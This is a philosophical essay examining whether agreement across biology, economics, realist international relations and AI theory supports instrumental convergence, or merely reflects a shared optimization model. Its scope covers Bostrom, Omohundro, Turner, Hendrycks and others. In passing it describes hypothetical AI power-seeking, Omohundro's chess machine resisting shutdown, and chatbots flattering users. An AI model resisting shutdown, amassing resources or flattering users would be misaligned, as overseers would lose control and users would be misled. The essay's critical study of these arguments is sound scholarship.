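# Does agreement across biology, economics, international relations and AI support instrumental convergence, or does it reflect a shared optimization model?

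## What is instrumental convergence, and who says several fields agree on it?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, above all survival, resources and power. The idea comes from the study of artificial intelligence (AI). People who worry about advanced AI rely heavily on it because it would let them predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its final goals.

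Similar conclusions turn up in other fields. Evolutionary biologists describe organisms that compete for food and territory, economists describe firms that try to grow and dominate their markets, and realists in international relations describe states that arm themselves against one another. These three fields and AI often model their subjects as optimizers. Their agreement looks like strong support for instrumental convergence, but the shared model alone might produce it, regardless of how real organisms, firms, states and machines behave.

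### Goals, means and the gap between them

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. Suppose a woman saves money to visit her grandchildren in Canada. Seeing them is her final goal, and the savings are an instrumental goal, as is the plane ticket. Her neighbour wants to paint, and he is saving too, for a year off work. Their final goals have nothing in common, yet anyone who knew only that both had plans could have guessed that both would want money. (Nobody would have guessed the plane ticket, which is useless to him.)

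Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this sort of guess into a general thesis. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argues that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that reaching them would raise an agent's chances of success under a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. For example, an agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged, because if someone rewrites them, it will no longer work for what it wants now.

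Bostrom credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic drives" in AI systems. Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because people don't have a drive to file tax returns, even though filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies.

His view of humans matters for any comparison with living things. He thinks survival is usually among our final goals. If so, a person who clings to life for its own sake only looks like an example of instrumental convergence. He also attributes much human accumulation of resources to the pursuit of status, mates, friends and influence. But he warns that a machine with no social rivals would not necessarily stop at modest resources, since it could use more for computation or defence. His case for expecting machines to acquire resources therefore rests on what resources can do, and he uses human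 behaviour mostly as an illustration.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) divides Bostrom's statement into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue those things. Bostrom asserts the first and takes it to imply the second. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the second is much harder to establish, because an agent has several goals at once and a means that serves one may undermine another. He gives the example that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

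Thorstad's main target is the even stronger claim that agents would pursue such things far enough to permanently disempower humanity, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He also notes, without developing the point, that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents have goals and optimize for them, often in the sense of maximizing expected utility. That point matters most for whether the four fields really agree, because people rely on the assumption of an optimizer when they infer that agents will pursue something from the fact that it would help them.

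Even Goal Realization has limits when the means is power, that is, control over resources and options that are useful for many goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine the claim. He finds at least an element of truth in it, but suspects that it may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, whether a laboratory or a seat in parliament gives someone more power depends on whether they want to find a cure or pass a law. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, for whom such trade-offs presumably matter less.

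### The parts of an optimization model

An optimization model predicts behaviour by finding the option that scores best. It has five parts:

- an actor, whose behaviour the model is meant to predict;
- a set of options open to that actor;
- an objective, the quantity that the modeller takes the actor to maximize;
- constraints, which fix what each option costs or leads to;
- a rule of choice, which in the standard case is simply to take the option with the highest score.

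Biologists usually treat an organism as the actor and its fitness as the objective. Economists use a firm and its profit, realists a state and its security, and AI theorists an agent and its reward. The actor need not calculate anything. Many people who use these models hold only that the actor behaves as if it were maximizing, a view called as-if maximization.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a clear example of an optimization model, the Markov decision process. The actor is an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Its options are policies, which are complete plans for what to do in each state. The constraints are the rules for where each action leads. The objective is the sum of the agent's rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and the rule of choice is to follow a policy that maximizes this sum.

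Extra options raise an agent's expected reward only if it tends to choose the better ones, and in the model that tendency comes from the rule of choice. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, an agent stuck in a single state can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, the average of the higher of two random draws. Turner and colleagues use these figures to show that a position with more options carries more power than a dead end. With three states the figure would be 3/4. But an agent that chooses at random expects 1/2 however many states it can choose from.

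### Who appeals to other fields

Probably the most developed argument from one field to another is in Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety. It starts from structural realism, a theory on which states seek power because of the situation they are in, whatever human nature is like and whatever values a particular state has. Hendrycks sets out five conditions under which seeking power is rational:

1. No higher authority protects the actors, so each must look after itself.
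2. Survival comes before every other goal.
3. The actors have some ability to harm one another.
4. They are rational, and they do not discount the future too steeply.
5. They cannot be certain of one another's intentions.

He then says he thinks some AI systems could meet the same conditions. An AI agent that works for criminals, or outside the control of any company or government, could not call the police, and hackers could destroy it. Developers often give their agents long-term goals and try to make them rational. An agent that cannot read others' intentions or credibly promise peace is in much the same position as a great power facing its rivals. Hendrycks grants that the conditions may not always hold. The review questions on *Alignment*, a page of the textbook's website, reduce the analogy to one shared assumption, that AI systems, like states, could aim to preserve themselves where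 no higher authority is sure to protect them.

Hendrycks gives two grounds for applying the second condition to AI. One is instrumental convergence itself, since an agent that does not survive cannot pursue anything else. The argument is therefore poor evidence for the survival part of instrumental convergence, because that part is one of its premises. Realism adds the step from wanting to survive to wanting power.

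His other argument is based on selection, a process in which some variants persist or multiply more than others. Agents that preserve themselves and spread their goals become more common over time, even if most agents never aimed at survival. This argument doesn't require any agent to compare options and choose the best, so it might hold where optimization fails.

Hendrycks is skeptical that everyone seeks power. A robot that has to fetch milk quickly would waste time by first trying to get rich. A driver who hates traffic could run for president to get a motorcade, but would do better to avoid rush hour. Power-seekers also provoke retaliation, and some agents have values that rule out the necessary means. In the same pages, he mentions companies that use monopoly power to raise prices and nations that bully their neighbours. He draws on all four fields for examples and analogies, but does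 not argue that their agreement is evidence for instrumental convergence.

Turner and colleagues make a smaller connection between fields. They mention turnpike theory and convergent evolution among earlier work on convergence. Turnpike theory is a branch of economics that studies which paths of accumulation tend to be optimal, and convergent evolution is the independent development of similar features, such as flight, in different lineages. They cite both as precedents for studying convergence and draw no support from them. It would be hard to do so, because turnpike theory is itself about optimal paths, and the evolution of wings in both birds and bats is little evidence of whether either seeks power.

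*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) includes a more direct appeal from the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna. In an interview for the review, she called instrumental convergence a very clear argument and added that "we can observe some of these effects in human systems and corporations". This is a passing claim about evidence, and she does not say which effects or corporations she means. Dominic Johnson and Bradley Thayer link biology to international relations by grounding realism in human evolution.

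Nobody seems to have argued the four-field claim in full. A reader has to assemble it from claims about pairs of fields: Hendrycks on states and AI, a remark by Krakovna on corporations and AI, and Johnson and Thayer on evolution and states. I don't think this counts against the claim itself, but it means no proponent has had to explain how much evidence the agreement provides, or why.

### What the agreement could be worth

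People usually value agreement because of consilience, the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell's word for the support a claim gains when separate lines of evidence lead to it. For example, in the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Some came from the jiggling of tiny particles in water, others from radioactivity or the blue of the sky. The estimates roughly agreed, and it is hard to think of a mistake that would have led them all to the same wrong number.

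Agreement is much weaker evidence when it has a common cause. If three weather apps forecast rain using data from the same service, a user who checks the second and third learns almost nothing new. The worry about instrumental convergence is that biology, economics, international relations and AI similarly agree because they share an optimization model. People can mean at least three different things by this worry.

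They may mean that the premises contain the conclusion. If power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, as Turner and colleagues define it, then power helps with a wide range of goals by definition, and no observation is needed to show it. Hendrycks concedes that this is mostly a tautology, and thinks the interesting question is whether power is rational to seek. In Thorstad's terms, the definition establishes Goal Realization but not Goal Pursuit. Whether money, territory or computing hardware confer power in this sense also remains an empirical question. Every valid deduction draws out what its premises already contain, so there is nothing wrong with doing that here, but it is a mistake to count the deduction as evidence in addition to whatever supports the premises.

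A different complaint is that the framework admits only descriptions that fit it. Philosophers call a finding theory-laden when its content depends on the theory used to obtain or describe it. For example, some chatbots agree with their users regardless of the facts. In the interview that Hadshar cites, Krakovna says one could see this as a form of power-seeking, since the chatbot builds influence over the user, but she thinks it is more likely a habit that training happened to reinforce. The same behaviour adds a case to the list only under the first description.

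Realists can also fit very different behaviours into their theory. A state that builds up its army is balancing internally, a state that joins an alliance is balancing externally, and a state that does neither may be prudently avoiding the punishment that overreach brings. Bostrom's example of the sea squirt raises the same problem. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. Bostrom reasonably uses this to show that the value of intelligence depends on an agent's goals and situation. But if an optimizer would both grow a brain and digest it, neither observation is much evidence about whether organisms are optimizers. We should ask what behaviour practitioners in each field would accept as a counterexample.

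The remaining objection is that the fields copied one another, which is a historical question about who read whom and who took which equations from where. Hendrycks borrows openly and legitimately, taking conditions from the study of states and checking whether machines could meet them. His conclusion about machines then depends on realism being right about states, so the two cannot count as independent findings. A copied model can still be true. One that biologists took from economists could be correct about both firms and animals, and biologists could since have tested it on independent data. Even if two fields had no contact, each could still have built its conclusion into its premises, so showing that they didn't copy each other would not make their arguments any less circular.

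## How did the same kind of model reach four fields?

Most of the documented borrowings pass through economics. Ecologists learned from economists how to reason about scarce resources, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market, and Stephen Omohundro built his theory of AI on a theorem from microeconomics. Economists had also borrowed the idea of selection from biology before Waltz used it, and two political scientists later drew on biology to defend realism.

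A field can borrow another field's mathematics, its objective, or just an analogy. The philosophers Tarja Knuuttila and Andrea Loettgers use the term "model template" for a mathematical form combined with a general idea of the systems it suits. For optimization models, the form is a quantity to maximize under constraints, and the idea is an actor with alternatives and something to gain. Neither is evidence that the model fits the field that borrows it. The historian Philip Mirowski argues in *More Heat than Light* (1989) that nineteenth-century economists modelled utility on the physics of energy. Even if he is right, the success of physics is not evidence about how consumers behave.

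### Economic models of animals

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern asked when a single scale of numbers could summarize someone's choices among gambles. They set out a few conditions. She can compare any two gambles, and her preferences don't run in circles. They don't jump when a probability changes very slightly. And if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when someone mixes the same third gamble into both. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

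EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose she would rather holiday in Rome than Paris, and in Paris than Leeds. She is indifferent between a certain trip to Paris and a lottery with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of Leeds. If we give Rome a utility of 1 and Leeds 0, Paris gets 0.7. These numbers only summarize her preferences, and the theorem would apply equally well if she liked Leeds best. Because the theorem leaves the content of preferences open, other fields could adopt it easily.

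Ecologists began with a simpler piece of economics. In 1966 Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka noted a close parallel between theory in economics and in population biology, and asked what an animal would eat if it fed as economically as possible. A bird that eats only the most rewarding insects spends a long time looking for them. If it accepts a poorer kind as well, it finds food sooner but spends more time chasing and handling prey for the food it gets. It should widen its diet as long as the time it saves in searching exceeds the extra time it spends in pursuit. Economists use the same marginal reasoning to work out how many workers a firm should hire. MacArthur and Pianka changed the objective to efficient feeding, assuming that efficient feeders leave more offspring. In 1977, "Economic Models in Ecology", a review in *Science* by David Rapport and James Turner, presented the economics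 of resource allocation as a framework for ecology in general.

Game theory reached biology with more of its mathematics intact. John Maynard Smith and George Price (1973) wanted to know why animals of the same species so often fight without seriously injuring each other. They kept the game theorist's strategies and payoffs, but measured the payoffs in fitness and let reproduction do the work of rational choice. Write W(A, B) for the payoff to an animal that plays A against an opponent that plays B. A strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either

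- W(S, S) > W(T, S), or
- W(S, S) = W(T, S) and W(S, T) > W(T, T).

A rare mutant that plays T mostly meets animals that play S, so its success depends first on whether T or S does better against S. If they do equally well, it depends on which does better in the occasional meetings with T. Game theorists already had something close to the first condition in the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching alone, but the second condition was new.

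Maynard Smith and Price simulated contests between animals on a computer. A population that always fought dangerously was unstable, because its members injured one another so often that more timid animals did better. So one of the first things biologists did with a tool from economics was explain restraint, which counts against the suspicion that an optimization model will produce power-seeking wherever someone applies it.

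The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff (2011) traced both this import and economists' later adoption of the biologists' version of game theory. He found that biologists tried to connect their models to particular empirical situations, while economists mostly explored concepts and possible explanations. The two fields shared a formal tool but not the evidence for any application of it.

### From natural selection to firms to states

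Realists got their model by a longer route, through economics. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, traces the neorealism of Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) to a crisis in the economics of the firm. By the 1940s economists had evidence that managers did not and could not make the calculations that profit maximization seemed to require. Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman drew on natural selection to argue that markets would favour the firms that happened to behave profitably, whatever their managers were thinking. Enke compared entrepreneurs to houseflies that survive a cold night because they happen to be indoors, not because they are cleverer than the flies that die outside.

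Waltz applied similar reasoning to states, arguing that they need not be rational, because competition punishes the imprudent and the others imitate whoever succeeds. He borrowed no equations, but he replaced profit with survival and openly defended the comparison as an analogy from a field with a well-developed theory to one without. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, complains that neorealists have based their claim to be scientific partly on "ostensible parallels to economics".

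The evidence for this line of influence is circumstantial. Waltz cites none of the three economists in the book. Rendall nevertheless calls their influence unmistakable and points to several resemblances. Waltz distinguishes competition from socialization much as Alchian distinguishes survival from imitation. Both men deny that their theories can predict what a particular actor will do. Waltz also treats the pursuit of security as an as-if assumption, as Friedman does, and even his prose resembles Friedman's. Waltz had studied economics as an undergraduate, which makes the connection more plausible, though he could have picked up such ideas without reading Alchian. He clearly drew on economics in general, since he explicitly compares states to firms.

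Natural selection became a weaker explanation as it moved from biology to economics and international relations. Animals produce far more young than can survive. Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that nothing comparable ensures a constant surplus of firms, and Rendall thinks her objection applies even more strongly to states, which now rarely die. Anyone who cites selection in all three fields as agreement has to show that it is strong enough in each.

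### From microeconomics to AI

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He expects these systems to represent their goals as economic utility functions. His earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), traces this architecture to von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

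Omohundro's argument starts with how inconsistency harms an agent. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever improving its situation by its own standards. An agent with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities may likewise accept a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. Omohundro calls such weaknesses vulnerabilities. He then uses the expected utility theorem to conclude that an agent with no vulnerabilities behaves as if it maximizes expected utility.

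Von Neumann and his successors started from axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro (2007) explains in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* that he changed this because it is hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history must obey a particular list of axioms, and easier to argue that it will be worse off if it doesn't.

He then claims that a system able to improve itself will look for its own vulnerabilities and remove them. He contrasts this with a male bird he once watched attack its reflection in a shiny car bumper every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this weakness only if birds kept encountering such bumpers, but a machine that can inspect itself could deal with problems that were new to it.

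Omohundro bases his argument for power-seeking on a claim about resources. Everything a system does takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), so more of these would help with almost any goal. He concludes that rational systems will use resources efficiently, protect themselves, acquire more resources and look for new ways to increase their utility. His example is a chess machine that resists being switched off, because it would then win no more games. Its goals eventually include building a spaceship, because most of the available matter and energy is in space.

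The theorem supports only part of this argument. Its axioms don't refer to survival or matter, and an agent that wanted only to be switched off at noon could satisfy all of them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) states the extra premise that most goals require physical and computational resources. This premise is about goals and the physical world, so it has to be defended separately from the theorem.

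*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to an earlier step, arguing that the theorem shows that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be exploited, but does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. Omohundro himself says that a system will have an incentive to remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013) attributes the pressure to designers. For example, the builders of a missile-defence system will want it to make consistent choices because lives depend on those choices. This seems right for missile defence, but it applies less to systems whose builders don't need consistency or can't achieve it.

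Omohundro took the mathematics from economics and left the objective open, since the mathematics works with any utility function. In the 2007 talk he calls *Homo economicus*, the economist's perfectly rational agent, a poor model of people and expects it to describe AIs much better. Experiments in which people break the axioms therefore do little damage to his argument, but he also can't claim much support from economists' success in predicting human behaviour. He draws on the other fields too. He says that competitors exploit irrational behaviour in both markets and nature, and he compares AIs whose only goal is acquisition to profit-maximizing corporations. His argument and the economic theory of choice rest on the same theorem, so they don't count as independent evidence.

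AI also got its model of an agent from a second source. The Markov decision process that Turner and colleagues use comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who worked in the 1950s on how to make a series of decisions over time. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, combined his methods with ideas from the psychology of animal learning. The agent in this model is also an optimizer, even though the model doesn't come from Omohundro's reading of von Neumann.

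### Does evolution support offensive realism?

In *The evolution of offensive realism* (2016), Johnson and Thayer argue at length that biology and international relations agree. Offensive realism is John Mearsheimer's theory that states seek as much power as they can because this is the safest policy where no higher authority protects them. Johnson and Thayer match the three patterns of behaviour Mearsheimer predicts to evolved human traits: self-help to egoism, power maximization to dominance, and fear to bias against outsiders. Thayer had earlier said in *Bringing in Darwin* that an evolutionary foundation would give realism the scientific legitimacy it lacked.

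Much of their case is observational. Male chimpanzees from Ngogo, in Uganda, repeatedly entered their neighbours' territory and killed males they found alone. By 2009 they had killed 18 chimpanzees, and the group went on to enlarge its territory by more than a fifth. Among undisturbed wolves in Alaska, killings between groups accounted for 39 to 65 percent of adult deaths. Across many small-scale human societies, about 15 percent of male deaths occurred in warfare, compared with about 1 percent in the United States and Europe in the twentieth century. Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki found that warfare was just as common among hunter-gatherers whose only neighbours were other hunter-gatherers, which is evidence against the worry that contact with more developed societies provoked this violence.

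These figures don't depend on Mearsheimer's realism or on an optimization model, because researchers can count wolves killed by other packs without assuming either.

The rest is reasoning about gains and losses. A group that runs short of a resource can sometimes use less of it or find a substitute, and it can move, trade or fight. Using less is not an option when the resource is food or water. If the other options are bad enough, the group does better by fighting, and selection should favour a disposition to fight when the odds are good. Trusting a dangerous stranger may be fatal, while avoiding a friendly one does little harm, so selection should favour fear of strangers. Johnson and Thayer also cite evidence that chimpanzees with larger territories weigh more and have more offspring, and they infer that natural selection favoured the killing.

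That inference was made before the effects on fitness had been measured. A later paper on the same chimpanzees, *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, notes that the fitness effects of such attacks had been discussed extensively but not investigated. It reports that the females had more young after the expansion and that more of the infants survived. This supports the adaptive explanation, but the evidence comes from one unusually successful community, and a present benefit doesn't establish why the behaviour evolved.

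Johnson and Thayer say that Mearsheimer identified his three patterns independently. This is plausible in the sense that he derived them from assumptions about states, not from watching chimpanzees. But Johnson and Thayer chose which traits to examine because his theory contains them. They reply that the three are among the most prominent features of social animals. Parental care is also among those features, and they would have found plenty of it if they had started from a theory of cooperation.

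They explain the match by saying that anarchy is a problem in both nature and international politics, and that similar traits arise as good solutions to it. This explanation applies the same model to both, in which actors without a protector face rivals over scarce resources and power is the best response. If the model is wrong about what works best under anarchy, both derivations fail.

Realism had already drawn on the idea of selection. If Rendall is right, Waltz took it from economists who had taken it from biology, so when biologists' reasoning about selection seems to confirm neorealism, part of the agreement comes from this shared origin. The overlap is only partial, because Waltz used selection as an analogy for how states survive or fail, whereas Johnson and Thayer make a literal claim about human ancestors and their genes. Most of Waltz's successors, including Mearsheimer, also dropped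 the selection argument and assumed that states are rational. That weakens the connection to Darwin but keeps the assumption of optimization, because rational states and well-adapted chimpanzees are both supposed to choose what benefits them.

Johnson and Thayer's theory also accommodates awkward cases rather easily. When small societies suppress hierarchy, they take the suppression as evidence of underlying competition for status, and they take the effort that peaceful institutions require as evidence of how strongly people are disposed to behave otherwise. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, but *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes a marked contrast between the two species. Bonobos often spend long periods with outsiders, and attacks as intense as those of chimpanzees are rarer among them. Johnson and Thayer attribute this to easier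 living conditions, with better food and no gorillas to compete with. This explanation may well be true, and it at least predicts when aggression should fall. But it means the observations support a claim about aggression under particular conditions, which is a good deal weaker than the claim in Johnson and Thayer's table that states and individuals want "all they can get" of power.

Humans and chimpanzees may not be two separate cases. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes that the two species have similar rates of lethal aggression between groups, but that we cannot know whether they inherited this aggression from a common ancestor or evolved it separately.

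A more serious difficulty for instrumental convergence is that Johnson and Thayer think evolution has led people, especially leaders, to enjoy power. A president who wants power because he enjoys it wants it as a final goal, whereas Mearsheimer's states want it only for security. So the two theories could agree perfectly about behaviour even though only Mearsheimer's described an instrumental goal. Power would still have been useful to the president's ancestors, which would explain why selection favoured enjoying it, but that usefulness would not be his reason for wanting it.

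The remaining evidence, the violence itself, gives some independent support to the claim that groups without a common authority often fight when they can do so at little risk to themselves. Applying that claim to states requires a further argument about how leaders' dispositions affect policy. Johnson and Thayer also extend their prediction to firms under weak regulation, but applying the same prediction to another kind of actor adds no new evidence.

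### What common descent leaves standing

None of this shows that the borrowed models are false. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that there are reasons for using expected utility "beyond academic habit and mathematical convenience", beginning with the problems that circular preferences cause. If that argument is sound, it doesn't matter that economists found it first. Ecologists also gathered their own evidence for the models they had borrowed. In 1977 John Krebs and colleagues tested a later version of MacArthur and Pianka's diet model by offering great tits large and small pieces of mealworm on a conveyor belt. The birds took both sizes when large pieces were scarce and became selective when large pieces were common, roughly as the model predicted, but they still took some small pieces that a perfect optimizer would have ignored.

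Krebs's result used no data from economics, so it is independent support, but only for the claim that great tits choose food fairly efficiently. The experiment did not test whether they would seek control over their surroundings. The models' shared ancestry weakens the four-field argument unless each field has similar tests of the pursuit of survival, resources and power, and those tests could have contradicted the prediction.

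| Borrower | Source field | What moved | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur and Pianka; Rapport and Turner | Economics | Marginal reasoning and models of resource allocation | Efficient feeding, standing in for fitness, became the objective |
| Maynard Smith and Price | Game theory | Mathematics of strategies and payoffs | Fitness replaced utility, and reproduction replaced rational choice |
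| Alchian, Enke and Friedman | Biology | Analogy with natural selection | Profit took the place of fitness |
| Waltz, on Rendall's account | Economics, and biology indirectly | Analogy with firms in a market | Survival replaced profit |
| Omohundro | Microeconomics | The expected utility theorem | Vulnerabilities replaced axioms, and he added a premise about resources |
| Johnson and Thayer | Biology | Field observations and adaptive reasoning | Evolved dispositions replaced anarchy between states as the basic cause |
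| Hendrycks | International relations | Five conditions that closely match Mearsheimer's assumptions | AI agents took the place of states |

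## Does assuming a maximizer already imply power-seeking?

Assuming that an actor is a maximizer does not imply that it seeks power. Any behaviour maximizes some objective, so the assumption alone rules nothing out. To derive power-seeking, a modeller has to add premises about what the actor wants, how long it is likely to last, what drawbacks its options have and what its rivals will do. If the four fields agree because they share an optimization model, their agreement must also depend on these extra premises, which one can check in each field.

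### Any behaviour maximizes something

Suppose a man spends his afternoons walking in circles round a car park. If we score every step he takes as 1 and every step he might have taken instead as 0, he maximizes his score perfectly. If he had gone home, we could have chosen different scores that he maximized by doing so. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, citing the AI researcher Rohin Shah, makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, because the agent could value that history above every other.

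Omohundro's argument from circular preferences identifies a mistake only if we already know something about what the agent wants. His driver, who circles between three cities, wastes her petrol only if she cares where she ends up. If she simply likes driving, she is getting what she wants.

Economists ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to do without psychology. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by their choices alone, an approach now called revealed preference. One of its conditions is that someone who picks tea when she could have had coffee won't pick coffee on another day when she could have had tea. A shopper who switches seems to break this rule, but she may like tea on Mondays and coffee on Tuesdays. Her choices can refute the theory only if the economist already assumes that Monday's tea and Tuesday's tea are the same good and that her tastes are stable.

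Economists usually also assume that a consumer would always prefer a little more of something. Without that premise, she might be indifferent between all possible baskets, and then whatever she bought would be optimal. So some of the theory's content comes from assuming that she is never satisfied. That assumption is a useful simplification for studying purchases, but it is risky in an argument about power, because an actor that always wants more has an obvious reason to want the means of getting it.

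### Working backwards from behaviour

AI researchers have studied the problem more formally in inverse reinforcement learning, where they observe what an agent does and try to work out which reward it is maximizing. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper, gives three reasons why many rewards can fit the same behaviour. First, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Second, doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Third, the agent may never have faced a choice where two quite different rewards would lead to different actions. For example, a woman who takes the 8.15 train every morning may want to get to work or may just like the train, and we could find out which if her office moved.

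Even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour does not identify its reward. But in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that for one class of problems, an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors, which set how much later rewards count. In these problems the agent also gains something from varying its choices, so it takes good actions more often than bad ones but doesn't always take the best.

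The same approach could help to separate final goals from instrumental ones. A miser and a man saving for a house may have identical bank statements for years. But when the house comes up for sale, or the money stops being useful for anything else, the miser will keep hoarding and the other man won't. A researcher who has only seen an animal, a firm or a state accumulate things where doing so is useful can't tell whether it wants them for their own sake or as a means to something else.

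All of this assumes that the agent plans well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) drops that assumption and concludes that behaviour alone then cannot reveal the reward, and that watching the agent in many more tasks may not help. If a grandfather always loses to his grandson at cards, we can't tell from his record whether he is a poor player who wants to win or a good one who wants to lose. Someone who infers from a state's behaviour that it wants power must likewise assume that the state is good at getting what it wants, and so can't use the same behaviour to show that it is.

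### An example with two seasons

Extra premises can reverse a maximizer's behaviour even in a simple case. A fisherman is certain to live through this season and has probability s of living through the next. He can fish by hand and catch 1 unit of fish each season, or he can spend this season building a boat, catch nothing, and catch k units next season if he is still alive. The boat represents power because he could use it for many things besides fishing.

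His expected catch is:

- 1 + s if he fishes by hand in both seasons;
- 0 + s × k if he builds first.

Building gives him a larger expected catch when sk > 1 + s, or equivalently when k > 1 + 1/s. Suppose the boat triples his catch (k = 3). If he has a 90% chance of surviving (s = 0.9), he expects 2.7 units from building and 1.9 from fishing by hand, so he builds. If his chance is 40%, he expects 1.2 from building and 1.4 from fishing by hand, so he doesn't build, even though he is maximizing his expected catch in both cases.

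Now suppose he needs only one unit in total, and more would be of no use to him. He is certain to get it if he fishes by hand this season, but if he builds the boat first, he gets it only if he survives. So as long as s is below 1, he will never build first, however good the boat is. But if he needs three units, he can't get them by hand, and with k = 3 he should build even if he will probably die. Tarsney makes a related distinction between agents that are easy and hard to please. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect mainly wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that finds most outcomes nearly worthless wants the power to bring about the few it values.

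The time horizon also matters. Suppose there is no last season, and the fisherman survives each season with the same probability s. Fishing by hand is then worth 1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s), while building first is worth ks/(1 − s). Building is better whenever k > 1/s. At s = 0.4, the boat is now worthwhile because he may have many seasons to use it.

Rivals can give the fisherman a reason to build a boat or a reason not to. If a boat doubles his catch (k = 2), a lone fisherman who might die would never build one, because he would give up one certain unit for a chance of one extra. But if raiders attack men without boats, so that he survives with probability 0.9 if he builds and 0.4 if he doesn't, he should build for safety. If his neighbours instead see a boat as a threat and attack whoever builds one, even a boat that triples his catch may not be worth building.

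| Circumstances | Fish by hand | Build first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 3, s = 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | Build |
| k = 3, s = 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Fish |
| k = 3, s = 0.4, no last season | 1.67 | 2.0 | Build |
| k = 2, s = 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | Fish |
| k = 2, raiders attack men without boats | 1.4 | 1.8 | Build |
| k = 3, neighbours attack men with boats | 1.9 | 1.2 | Fish |
| Needs one unit, k = 3, s = 0.9 | 100% chance of enough | 90% chance of enough | Fish |
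| Needs three units, k = 3, s = 0.4 | No chance of enough | 40% chance of enough | Build |

Nothing in the table requires the fisherman to take anything from anyone else. That would need a further premise, because one actor's power doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they would go along with any other suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

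### Finding the premise that matters

Herbert Simon, a political scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, analyzed real theories in much the same way. Simon (1985) observes in *Human Nature in Politics* that the economist's theory of rationality "assumes nothing about the actor's goals", so it can't predict much until someone specifies those goals and the actor's beliefs about the situation.

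One of his examples is Duverger's law, which holds that elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins tend to produce two-party systems. Political scientists explain this by saying that rational voters don't waste their votes on candidates who can't win. Simon lists what the explanation assumes about a voter:

- she ranks the candidates and votes to get one as high as possible on her list elected;
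- she thinks a single vote might decide the election;
- she is confident that she knows which two candidates are ahead;
- she puts little value on showing public support for her favourite if he is going to lose.

A voter who wants to show support for a small party will vote for it, and she is just as rational. Simon concludes that the explanation of the law depends mostly on assumptions about voters' aims and beliefs, and that researchers have to test those assumptions.

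In each field, we can hold the rule of choice fixed, change the other premises one at a time, and see which changes make the power-seeking disappear. In the fisherman's case, several do, including a shorter life and a goal he can satisfy this season.

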